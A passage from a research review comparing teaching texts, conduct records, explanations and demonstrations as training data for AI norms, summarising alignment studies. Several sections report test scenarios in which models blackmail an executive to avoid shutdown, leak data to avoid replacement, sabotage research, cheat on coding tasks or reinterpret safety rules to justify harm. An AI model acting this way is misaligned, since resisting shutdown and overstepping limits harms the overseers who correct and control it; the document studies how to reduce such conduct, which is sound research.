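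Parents pass on much besides stories, and the study didn't record which tales anyone had heard. The tales may also reflect old practices. Societies that farmed with the plough before contact with Europeans, or in which men did most of the farm work, tend to have tales with more dominant men. If the farming came first, these tales partly describe how people lived, which makes it harder to separate teaching texts from descriptions of conduct. Unlike in *Goofus and Gallant*, cheats often come out ahead in these tales, so a model that learned to copy the successful character would often learn to cheat.

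### Public agreement with written AI principles

A more direct way to test a teaching text is to compare judgments based on it with the public's own. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave, which the participants didn't read. The researchers compared the two rankings.

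On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Participants disagreed with the model mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had picked prompts likely to divide opinion, so agreement on routine requests may well be higher.

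If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, guessing would give 50%. A more useful baseline would be the same model ranking the answers without the Spec, but OpenAI did not report one. It acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the Spec, so some of the 80% could come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Participants also judged each answer in isolation. A permissive answer might look harmless in one conversation even if a rule allowing it could help somebody manipulate people on a large scale. People who thought about the rule might approve of a stricter answer than the one they ranked first. OpenAI changed some parts of the Spec after the study and rejected other proposals, but did not ask participants whether they endorsed the new wording.

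*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) started from the public's principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public proposed guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them into a constitution, and fine-tuned a model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, but adds that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule.

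Voting on a principle measures endorsement directly, which ranking a few answers does not. But the vote covers only the principle's wording, and people who approve of that may object to what a model does with it. When *C3AI* appeared, researchers had yet to establish how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Participants in the earlier project voted on rules without seeing the model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI's participants judged behaviour but were not shown the rules.

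### Choices compared with written instructions

In an experiment on private preferences, an AI predicted people's choices better from their earlier choices than from their written instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times, and then to write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. The researchers gave each person's earlier choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and the same person's instructions to another copy, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted. The AI's choices could determine a participant's bonus, which gave participants a financial reason to write good instructions.

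| What the AI received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's earlier choices | 74% |

Choices predicted what people endorsed slightly better than instructions did. The difference is statistically clear but small, at about 0.4 of a question in 13. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, and instructions for 28%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as those choices weren't easy ones.

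Claude's descriptions did almost as well as the choices, so text itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The participants' own instructions averaged only 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's, and often mentioned the highest prize or the chance of winning where Claude wrote about expected value. A carefully drafted code might also express people's preferences better than most of them could themselves. Participants were also poor judges of the two methods. Where one copy of the AI was more accurate, only 56% chose it to act for them, which isn't significantly better than guessing.

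The test favours choices over instructions, however, because it scores predictions against other choices. Someone might write "always go for the higher average payout" and then nervously take a sure win. The instruction would predict the wrong choice, even if it states what the person would stand by on reflection. Ellis and Huang suggest testing cases where stated and revealed preferences may differ, such as those involving impatience or a wish to look good.

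Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied ratings of AI answers, which are closer to the data that developers train on. The ratings come from PRISM, a public dataset from 2023. Participants first said how important qualities such as safety and factual accuracy were to them in an answer. They then rated answers to their own prompts, up to four at a time, each from a different model. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

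The survey had not asked about length, but length had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, yet extra phrases of caution were associated with an increase of only 0.05 points. Those phrases are a poor measure of what people mean by safety, because they had almost no connection with how safe participants thought an answer was. The small increase is therefore weak evidence that people don't mean what they say about safety.

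The result changed when the researchers scored each model on each quality by how other participants had perceived its answers. Participants who gave a quality more priority did rate models higher if others considered those models strong on it. Some of the apparent gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore comes from how researchers measure them.

Ratings revealed little about individuals. The most useful personal information improved predictions of which of two answers someone would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. There was little data on each person, with a median of six conversations per participant.

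### Why private choices may not carry over to moral norms

A choice between lotteries affects only the chooser, so someone who takes the safe option needn't think that others should take it. A moral norm applies to other people as well, and to the person who holds it even when it is inconvenient, so a person can want something and still approve of a rule against it.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if that would save more lives, but were unwilling to own such a car. Sales records would show which cars people want for themselves, so a model trained on them could predict sales very well and still be wrong about what buyers think cars should do.

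The lottery experiment also left out most of the pressures that make everyday conduct misleading, such as compulsive feeds or a mistaken belief that the neighbours disapprove. Its results apply best where people aren't trying to impress anyone and are unlikely to regret much. Ratings of AI answers are an intermediate case. Many PRISM conversations were about values or controversial subjects, but a participant could rate a clear, thorough answer highly while disagreeing with its moral position.

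### How the two kinds of norm relate to attitudes and behaviour

Psychologists have more evidence on the related question of whether people's attitudes depend more on what others approve of (injunctive norms) or on what others do (descriptive norms). *The Influence of Social Norms in Consumer Decision Making* (Melnyk, van Herpen and van Trijp, 2010) combined 200 studies and found that injunctive norms had the larger effect on attitudes and descriptive norms the larger effect on behaviour. A later analysis of 297 studies by Melnyk, van Herpen and colleagues (2019) again found that descriptive norms affected behaviour more, while injunctive norms were more strongly related to intentions.

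*They approve but they don't act* reports an experiment on voluntary carbon offsetting, which few people do. Telling participants that others approved of offsetting improved their attitude towards it and raised their intention to do it, though this information explained only about 3% of the variation in attitudes. Telling them how common offsetting was had no significant effect on either. Similarly, Deutchman and colleagues found that learning how common an act is barely changed people's own moral judgment of it.

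Attitudes are closer to endorsement than behaviour is, so these results give some reason to expect teaching texts to predict endorsement better than conduct records do. The contrast is less sharp in *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors*, where both kinds of norm had medium to large correlations with intentions and with each other. In *The Influence of Social Norms on Consumer Behavior*, Melnyk, Carrillat and Melnyk (2021) recommend telling consumers what most people do, but also conclude that social norms can lead to private acceptance as well as outward compliance.

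These studies are also only indirect evidence about training data, because they relate a person's attitudes to what that person believes, or has just heard, about other people. None of them used an etiquette guide or a log of behaviour to predict attitudes. Where a study finds only a correlation, people's attitudes may be shaping their beliefs about others instead.

### Models trained on mixed text

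The most accurate predictions of approval come from large language models, whose training text mixes all kinds of sources. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 acts with 15 places to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had ratings from 555 American adults, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four models, all since superseded, estimated each scenario's average rating.

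The researchers scored the models by their mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − mᵢ|

where n is the number of scenarios, pᵢ is the model's estimate for scenario i and mᵢ is the average human rating. They scored each person in the same way, using that person's own ratings as p.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
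| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The models' estimates accounted for 82% to 91% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios. GPT-5 did best on this measure despite its larger error, so it was better at ordering the scenarios than at placing them on the scale.

The comparison with people favours the models, because the models had to estimate the average while the people gave their own ratings. The typical standard error of the averages, 0.32, implies that individual ratings of one scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Someone who knew every average exactly, but reported their own opinions, would have an error of about 1.6 if those opinions differed from the averages by the usual amount. The participants might have done much better if the researchers had asked them to guess the average.

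Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is mainly a person's estimate of a shared standard. If so, the models predicted an injunctive norm, not endorsement. If the ratings were personal opinions, the result does concern endorsement, but the models and the people were doing different tasks, so the models didn't outperform them. In either case, the models predicted average ratings with high accuracy, though an average can hide disagreement, as a single label can for a forum thread.

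The models tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more appropriate than people did (at least 6.1, against 4.6), possibly because it is so common in films and novels. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film. Three rated reading in church too low, where people probably had hymns and scripture in mind.

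Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of about 0.49. If k models have equally large errors with an average correlation of r, combining them multiplies the typical error by

√[r + (1 − r)/k]

With four models and r = 0.49, this is about 0.79, whereas independent errors would give 0.50. Asking several models is therefore a weak check on any one of them. (A little of the correlation comes from chance variation in the human averages, which counts as an error for every model.)

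This is good evidence that text contains a lot of information about what Americans find appropriate, but it can't show which text the information came from. The models could have learned how people judge crying on a bus from etiquette columns, novels or forum complaints. Later training on people's preferences may also have helped.

### Which source to use for which question

The best source seems to depend on what a developer wants to predict. The rankings below are judgments drawn from separate studies, except in the first row.

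| What to predict | Likely order, best first | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A person's next private choice | The person's past choices; the person's written instructions | Yes, for lotteries |
| Approval of a convention, such as where to stand on an escalator | Conduct records; teaching texts; case verdicts | None found |
| Approval of a general rule about harm or fairness | Teaching texts; case verdicts; conduct records | None found |
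| Judgment of a particular dispute | Case verdicts; teaching texts; conduct records | None found |

Conduct records are the best predictor of which conventions people endorse, because a convention being common is itself a reason to follow it. That reason doesn't apply to harm and fairness, where conduct records are the worst predictor and teaching texts are the best by only a narrow margin. The folklore study found weak links with individual attitudes, and OpenAI's 80% may be partly due to the model that applied the text. Case verdicts should predict best on disputes because the voters consider excuses that a general rule leaves out, though in close cases the verdict depends heavily on who votes.

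Where it is practical, asking the people concerned is better than relying on teaching texts, conduct records or case verdicts, which are useful mainly for questions that nobody has asked. A general-purpose model may already predict average approval of everyday acts well, so an extra dataset should be tested on whether it improves those predictions, particularly in cases such as reading in church, where several models make the same mistake. No published experiment seems to have added each of these sources separately to the same model and compared its predictions with the same people's private ratings.

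### When an AI acts for someone

Even a perfect record of what people endorse in one another could mislead a developer, because people may not hold an AI to the same norms. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this with two economic games. In the first, the Dictator Game, one player divides £10 and the other has to accept the result. A representative British sample of 1,153 adults rated all 11 whole-pound splits. Half read that the first player had chosen the split, and half that the player had left the choice to a large language model.

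Each participant could earn a 50p bonus by choosing the answer that most others in the same group would choose. This gives people a reason to report what they think others believe rather than their own opinion, so the method measures injunctive norms. The four possible answers ran from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate) in equal steps of about 0.67.

| Amount given to the other player | How much lower the rating was when a language model decided |
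|---|---|
| £0 | 0.10 |
| £2 | 0.17 |
| £4 | 0.21 |
| £5 | 0.20 |
| £7 | 0.10 |
| £10 | −0.07 (not significant) |

Participants in both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice. But they rated every split from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when a language model had made it, by up to about a third of a step. The difference was larger for splits that favoured the player who had delegated the decision. They rated even an equal split 0.20 lower, so they may have objected partly to delegating the decision at all.

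In the second game, the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject an offer, which leaves both with nothing. Here 1,505 American adults rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer. Overall, they judged rejections by a language model no differently from rejections by a person. They did find it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a language model than one from another person, but the difference was significant only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. The researchers had expected a larger difference for stingy offers. Anger at unfair treatment by a machine would have produced that pattern, so it can't be the main explanation.

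People thus seem to apply a stricter norm to a language model that divides money for someone, but not to one that turns down an offer. This difference would not show up in a magazine strip about sharing, a log of how people split bills or a forum thread about an inheritance, because everyone in them is human. Predictions based on these sources would correctly rank the equal split as best but overstate how acceptable people find it when an AI makes it. OpenAI's and PRISM's participants judged AI systems by what they wrote, and people may apply yet another standard to a model that spends a user's money.

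## What models learn from explanations and from demonstrations

A developer who has settled on a norm still has to decide how to put it into the training data. They can include text that states the norm, perhaps with the reasons for it, or demonstrations of somebody following it. Parents face much the same choice, and psychologists studied both methods in children long before anyone tried them on language models.

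In *Elicitation of Charitable Behavior in Children*, 120 children aged about ten watched an adult win gift certificates at a miniature bowling game and give them to charity. Of the children, 57 (48%) then gave too. The experiment supported the prediction that children give more after watching an adult give. *Preaching and Practicing* (Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes, 1967) separately varied the standard an adult taught children for rewarding themselves and the standard the adult followed. Each was either strict or lenient. Children kept to the strict standard most when the adult both taught and followed it.

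The content of the lesson matters too. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, Eisenberg and Geisheker had 278 children aged about eight to ten listen to an adult preach about sharing. Some children heard an appeal to empathy, some an appeal to a norm, and some a neutral message. The appeal to empathy increased giving.

Research on language models has produced similar findings, but the comparison with children is only approximate. For a child, hearing a lecture and watching an adult are different experiences, whereas a language model receives both as text and is trained on both with the same loss function. Any difference between the effects of explanation and demonstration must therefore come from what the text contains.

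### Refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to correct a serious fault in its models. In one invented scenario, a model working as a company's agent reads in its emails that the company is about to shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time.

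Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in Anthropic's training in good conduct, which consisted almost entirely of chats and included hardly any examples of an AI using tools on its own. They tested remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, a model since superseded, and averaged its rate of misconduct over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The table gives the results, with the size of each dataset in tokens (words or pieces of words).

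| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusals in very similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain refusals had a surprisingly small effect. Training on them reduced misconduct by only a third, even though there were about 10,000 of them and each showed an AI turning down a temptation much like the ones in the test.

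To get refusals with fuller reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions for writing its answers. The most effective version told it to admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules, and argue against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to people. They deleted these instructions before training so the trained model would learn to reason this way without them.

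Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison supports this, but the two sets of answers differ in more than their reasons. In the published samples, the answer written with the extra instructions proposes documenting the problem, stating disagreement and going through proper channels. The answer written without them also rejects sabotage on ethical grounds, because it "would compromise my integrity". The experiment therefore compares brief reasons with fuller ones and, to some extent, a bare refusal with one that offers an honest alternative.

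### Advice to somebody else

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on a larger share of the network without waiting for human approval. The assistant declines to say how large that share should be. It asks what went wrong when an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, suggests acting faster on steps that are easy to reverse, and explains why people should approve the rest.

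Nothing in these conversations resembles an AI agent with a chance to blackmail its employer, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of the other approach. Anthropic trained it on near-copies, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the newer methods. (The two models differ in other ways as well.)

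The results depended heavily on how the researchers produced the advice. Claude drafted each scenario from a section of the constitution, revised it, and answered it with instructions to follow that section. It then reviewed the whole conversation and rewrote the answer to fit the section better. When the researchers skipped the scenario revision, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error, but when they skipped the final rewrite it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

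Those unrewritten answers were also thoughtful advice, so giving reasons can't be enough. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a test of advice with the same recommendations but no reasons, which would have separated the two effects.

### Documents and stories about a constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document training to teach its content directly. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts discussing the constitution, along with fiction about AIs that act in line with it. They then trained a base model on this material, followed by general chat transcripts. With a large set that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

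They expected this to help because they think a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned about AIs from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous machines. They found some support for this in the research-sabotage scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories reduced misconduct on its own, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

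In a later experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The narrator of each story describes how the AI character reaches a decision, including how it handles criticism or sets limits in a difficult conversation, whereas *Goofus and Gallant* shows little beyond the boys' conduct. Each story is therefore both an explanation and a demonstration. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters, and suggest that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

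They also checked whether the effect survives later training. They ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model, using tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions first trained on constitutional documents kept their lead throughout.

The models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A person can likewise report a group's injunctive norm accurately without endorsing it, but it is unclear how far that comparison applies to models.

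### "Anthropic wants" and "Claude tends to"

Kutasov and colleagues also varied how the documents presented the constitution. Some stated that Anthropic wants Claude to behave in a certain way, some that Claude tends to behave that way, and some that Claude prefers to. This comes close to comparing an injunctive norm, a descriptive norm and an endorsement of the same content, so it is one of the most relevant experiments on whether to teach models what ought to happen or what does happen.

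The published account gives the scores for each wording only in a chart, and its conclusion is about format. The researchers also made a chat version of each wording, in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the content of the document. The documents did better than the chats on tests of whether the model recalled the constitution and avoided inventing parts of it, but were only slightly ahead on open-ended questions about values.

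In another comparison, the most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think this works better than treating the constitution as a list of prescriptions. But free discussion can include both what Anthropic wants and what Claude does, so the comparison doesn't settle which of these two wordings is better.

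In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 synthetic documents. The documents described competent institutions as routinely considering animal welfare and getting better results, but never told the reader to care about animals. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions with compassionate answers.

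The result shows that descriptive wording can change a model's answers, but not that it works better than commands, since no version of the documents contained commands. The comparison with the question-and-answer data isn't a fair test of format either, because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained both models on 5,000 unrelated examples.

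### One set of cheese preferences, two lessons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that documents might help because a demonstration shows what to do in one case but usually fits several general lessons. Model specification midtraining adds a stage between the original training and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from synthetic documents about its specification. These documents are meant to indicate which lesson the later demonstrations illustrate.

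The researchers tested this with preferences about cheese. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie might prefer affordable things, prefer American things, or just like cream cheese. They wrote two specifications for the same set of cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

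Probability theory gives a simplified picture of what happened. Let A be the lesson about affordability, B the lesson about America, and D the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

If the cheese preferences are equally likely under both lessons, the last factor is 1, and adding more demonstrations doesn't change the odds. The documents change the first factor, the odds before the model sees any demonstrations. Language models don't carry out this calculation, but it shows why a few documents could matter when the demonstrations are ambiguous.

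A later replication found a weaker and less regular effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They pointed out that documents praising American things could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. To isolate the joint effect, they measured the strength T of each value in four conditions and computed

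T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

A positive result means that the documents and the cheese chats together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 results (two values in six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a joint effect for America but not for affordability. In several models, the documents alone produced most of the change. That is still evidence that text about a value can change a model's preferences, but it only partly supports the idea that the text determines how the model interprets demonstrations.

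### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also applied the method to scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. Their specification explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why "the end justifies the means" is a bad guide for a model with limited knowledge. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short, single-turn conversations with no tools or emails.

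The table gives the rate of misconduct in two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Baines and colleagues measured the figures in brackets using the published models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

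The main result therefore holds up, especially for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, Baines and colleagues measured an advantage over demonstrations with reasoning of about three points instead of seven. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without documents if it had enough demonstrations with reasoning. With the documents, however, the models needed between 10 and 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same level.

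Documents and demonstrations together worked much better than either alone, which agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' view that combining principles and demonstrations works best. Rosenhan and colleagues found the same in children.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of reasons against bare rules in a further experiment. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the values and motives behind each rule, and one split each rule into many detailed subrules. The two longer specifications were equal in length, and all three produced the same amount of training data.

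Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone. Their effects differed more on policy misuse, the researchers' term for reasoning in which the model reinterprets one of its own safety rules so that it seems to justify a harmful act.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

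A reason shows what a rule is for, so it excludes readings that would defeat that purpose, while subrules exclude only the misreadings their writer thought of. This would explain the pattern in Qwen2.5, though the difference between reasons and subrules in Qwen3 is only two points. The experiment covers five rules about one kind of situation. A rule that must be applied the same way every time, such as a limit on sugar in school meals, may gain more from detailed subrules.

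### When the documents had little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reached a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose a good action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose a bad action, and a third on neither set. All three copies then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar questions.

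On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, and the differences remained after the reasoning training. The differences were smaller on questions slightly less similar to the documents. In more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. On tasks that required the models to act, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies didn't differ significantly on average.

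Sometimes the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs even behaved best. OpenAI has no good explanation for this, but suggests that any documents about misconduct may make the subject more prominent and so help the model learn from later training. If so, some of the benefit that other researchers attribute to good examples or good reasons could come from the topic alone. Testing this would require a comparison set of documents about the same topic with the opposite message. OpenAI used one, but Kutasov and colleagues' published experiments did not.

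A team at Google DeepMind then adapted the methods of Li and Kutasov to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of desirable traits, then generated documents about a Gemini with those traits and chats in which Gemini shows them. Four tests covered situations unlike the training data, including a simulated therapy client whose delusions the model should not confirm. The chats helped on all four tests. The documents helped on most and often added to the benefit of the chats. However, the team spent many weeks without a positive result from the documents and often damaged the model's other abilities.

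To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the team wrote chats in which it did so, but the trained model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but the set contained too few cases in which the right response was just to answer. Moral tales have the same weakness, since nearly every situation in them calls for the virtue the tale is about.

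### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the four designs. "Distant tests" are those that differ most from the training documents.

| Researchers | Subject of the documents | Training afterwards | Effect on distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and AIs that act on it | General chat, then in some cases rewards for harmlessness | Large |
| Li and colleagues | A specification and its reasons | Demonstrations of good answers | Large in combination |
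| OpenAI | Fictional AIs that choose well or badly | Mathematics, coding and reasoning; no safety training | Little or none |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini with a list of good traits | Chats that show the traits, mixed with ordinary chats | Positive on most tests |

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and one of Anthropic's largest sets had about 300 million. Whether the documents gave reasons is not a sufficient explanation on its own either, because OpenAI's documents also explained why each AI had avoided the alternative.

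The training that followed the documents may better explain the difference. Li and colleagues, like Google DeepMind, gave their models demonstrations of the conduct that the documents described, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its test was close to the "documents only" condition that did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiment. But later training can't fully explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail to 19% with documents, stories and general chat alone.

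It may also matter whom the documents are about. Anthropic's documents describe Claude, the character the model will later play, and Google DeepMind's describe Gemini. OpenAI's dataset features invented AIs with names like Astra and Quill. A model could learn that these invented AIs behave well without changing how it behaves as an assistant.

Finally, the choice of test exaggerates the disagreement. Blackmail is central to Anthropic's results, and it is one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's copies clearly differed in how well they behaved. On blackmail, the copy trained on good AIs did better than the copy trained on bad ones. If OpenAI had tested only blackmail, its report would have been much more favourable.

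### A few contrary examples

Developers can't guarantee that every demonstration agrees with the specification. To see how much disagreement a model tolerates, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments where both policies lead to the same crew, and tested them on assignments where the policies differ.

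The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, had about 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens of documents. After training on the charter documents, it followed the charter in 90% of test cases. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the clerk broke the charter to save money reduced that rate to 13%.

This looks alarming, but the 2% is misleading. The other 98% of the demonstrations fitted both policies equally well, so every demonstration that could distinguish them favoured the cheapest crew. Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence can add up. Suppose that the documents make the charter a million times likelier than cost-cutting, and that each contrary example is three times likelier under cost-cutting. Since 3¹³ is about 1.6 million, 13 contrary examples are enough to reverse the odds. (These numbers are invented.)

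The repeat of the email-agent test is more worrying because the remaining demonstrations did show good conduct. Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6% of the time when trained with the documents and no bad demonstrations. This rose to 31% when 2% of the demonstrations were bad, and to 67%, the same as the untreated model, when 20% were. The documents still helped, since without them the model misbehaved 44% of the time with no bad demonstrations and 65% of the time when 2% were bad. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting level only when 80% of the demonstrations were bad.

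Baines and colleagues also asked whether a model applies rules that it has only read about. The demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven deciding clauses. With the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two clauses rose from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, rose from 26% to 37%. These gains depended partly on worked examples in the documents, and they shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the examples of those two clauses with the same amount of general description.

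This finding makes it harder to separate the effects of explanation and demonstration, because documents and stories usually describe what an AI did in particular cases, and a model can learn from those examples as well as from the reasons given. A test of explanation alone would need documents with no worked cases, and on this evidence it would probably show a smaller effect.

### Stating a norm and following it

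In several of these experiments, models learned to state a norm before, or without, learning to follow it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits when asked questions such as "What are three important values?", but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the voyage experiment, the models with and without the 164 contrary examples endorsed the charter about equally often when questioned, but one mostly followed it and the other mostly didn't.

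The way a model practises the task can also widen this gap. When Baines and colleagues gave a Gemma model ambiguous assignments as demonstrations, the charter documents raised its rate of charter choices by 34%. When the model learned the same task by trial and error, the difference was 8%. Versions that reasoned in writing first often considered the charter's criteria, and sometimes quoted its exact wording, but then chose the cheaper crew. The researchers aren't sure whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

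The children's experiments compared what an adult said with what the adult did. With AI models, the model produces both the words and the conduct, so asking it about its values is a poor test of whether the training worked.

A description of a value is also a poor guide to what else a model will learn from examples of it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time, using values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, then tested them on 66 values. Let a be how well a model follows a second value before the training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ how well it does afterwards. When a′ is at least as large as a, the spread from the first value to the second is

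G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so G = 0.25. For a fall, G is the change divided by a.

The researchers tried to predict G without running the training. Similarity between written descriptions of the two values was barely predictive, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value in context reached 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. The text-comparison method that had failed on the descriptions also predicted G substantially better when it was given examples of each value in use.

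Two values can therefore seem similar when described and still have different effects when a model learns them from examples. Developers who choose principles by reading and discussing them could miss such side effects. Liu and colleagues trained only on examples and preferences, so their experiments don't show that training on descriptions fails.

### Demonstrations are not conduct records

All of these demonstrations were made as examples of good conduct. Language models wrote them, filters removed the bad ones, and in the most successful sets another pass rewrote them to fit a constitution or a list of traits. They are more like Gallant's behaviour in a comic strip than a record of what passengers do on a bus. Documents stating that "Claude tends to" do something are similar, since they describe conduct Anthropic hopes to produce. The experiments therefore compare two ways of teaching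 a norm rather than comparing taught norms with practised ones.

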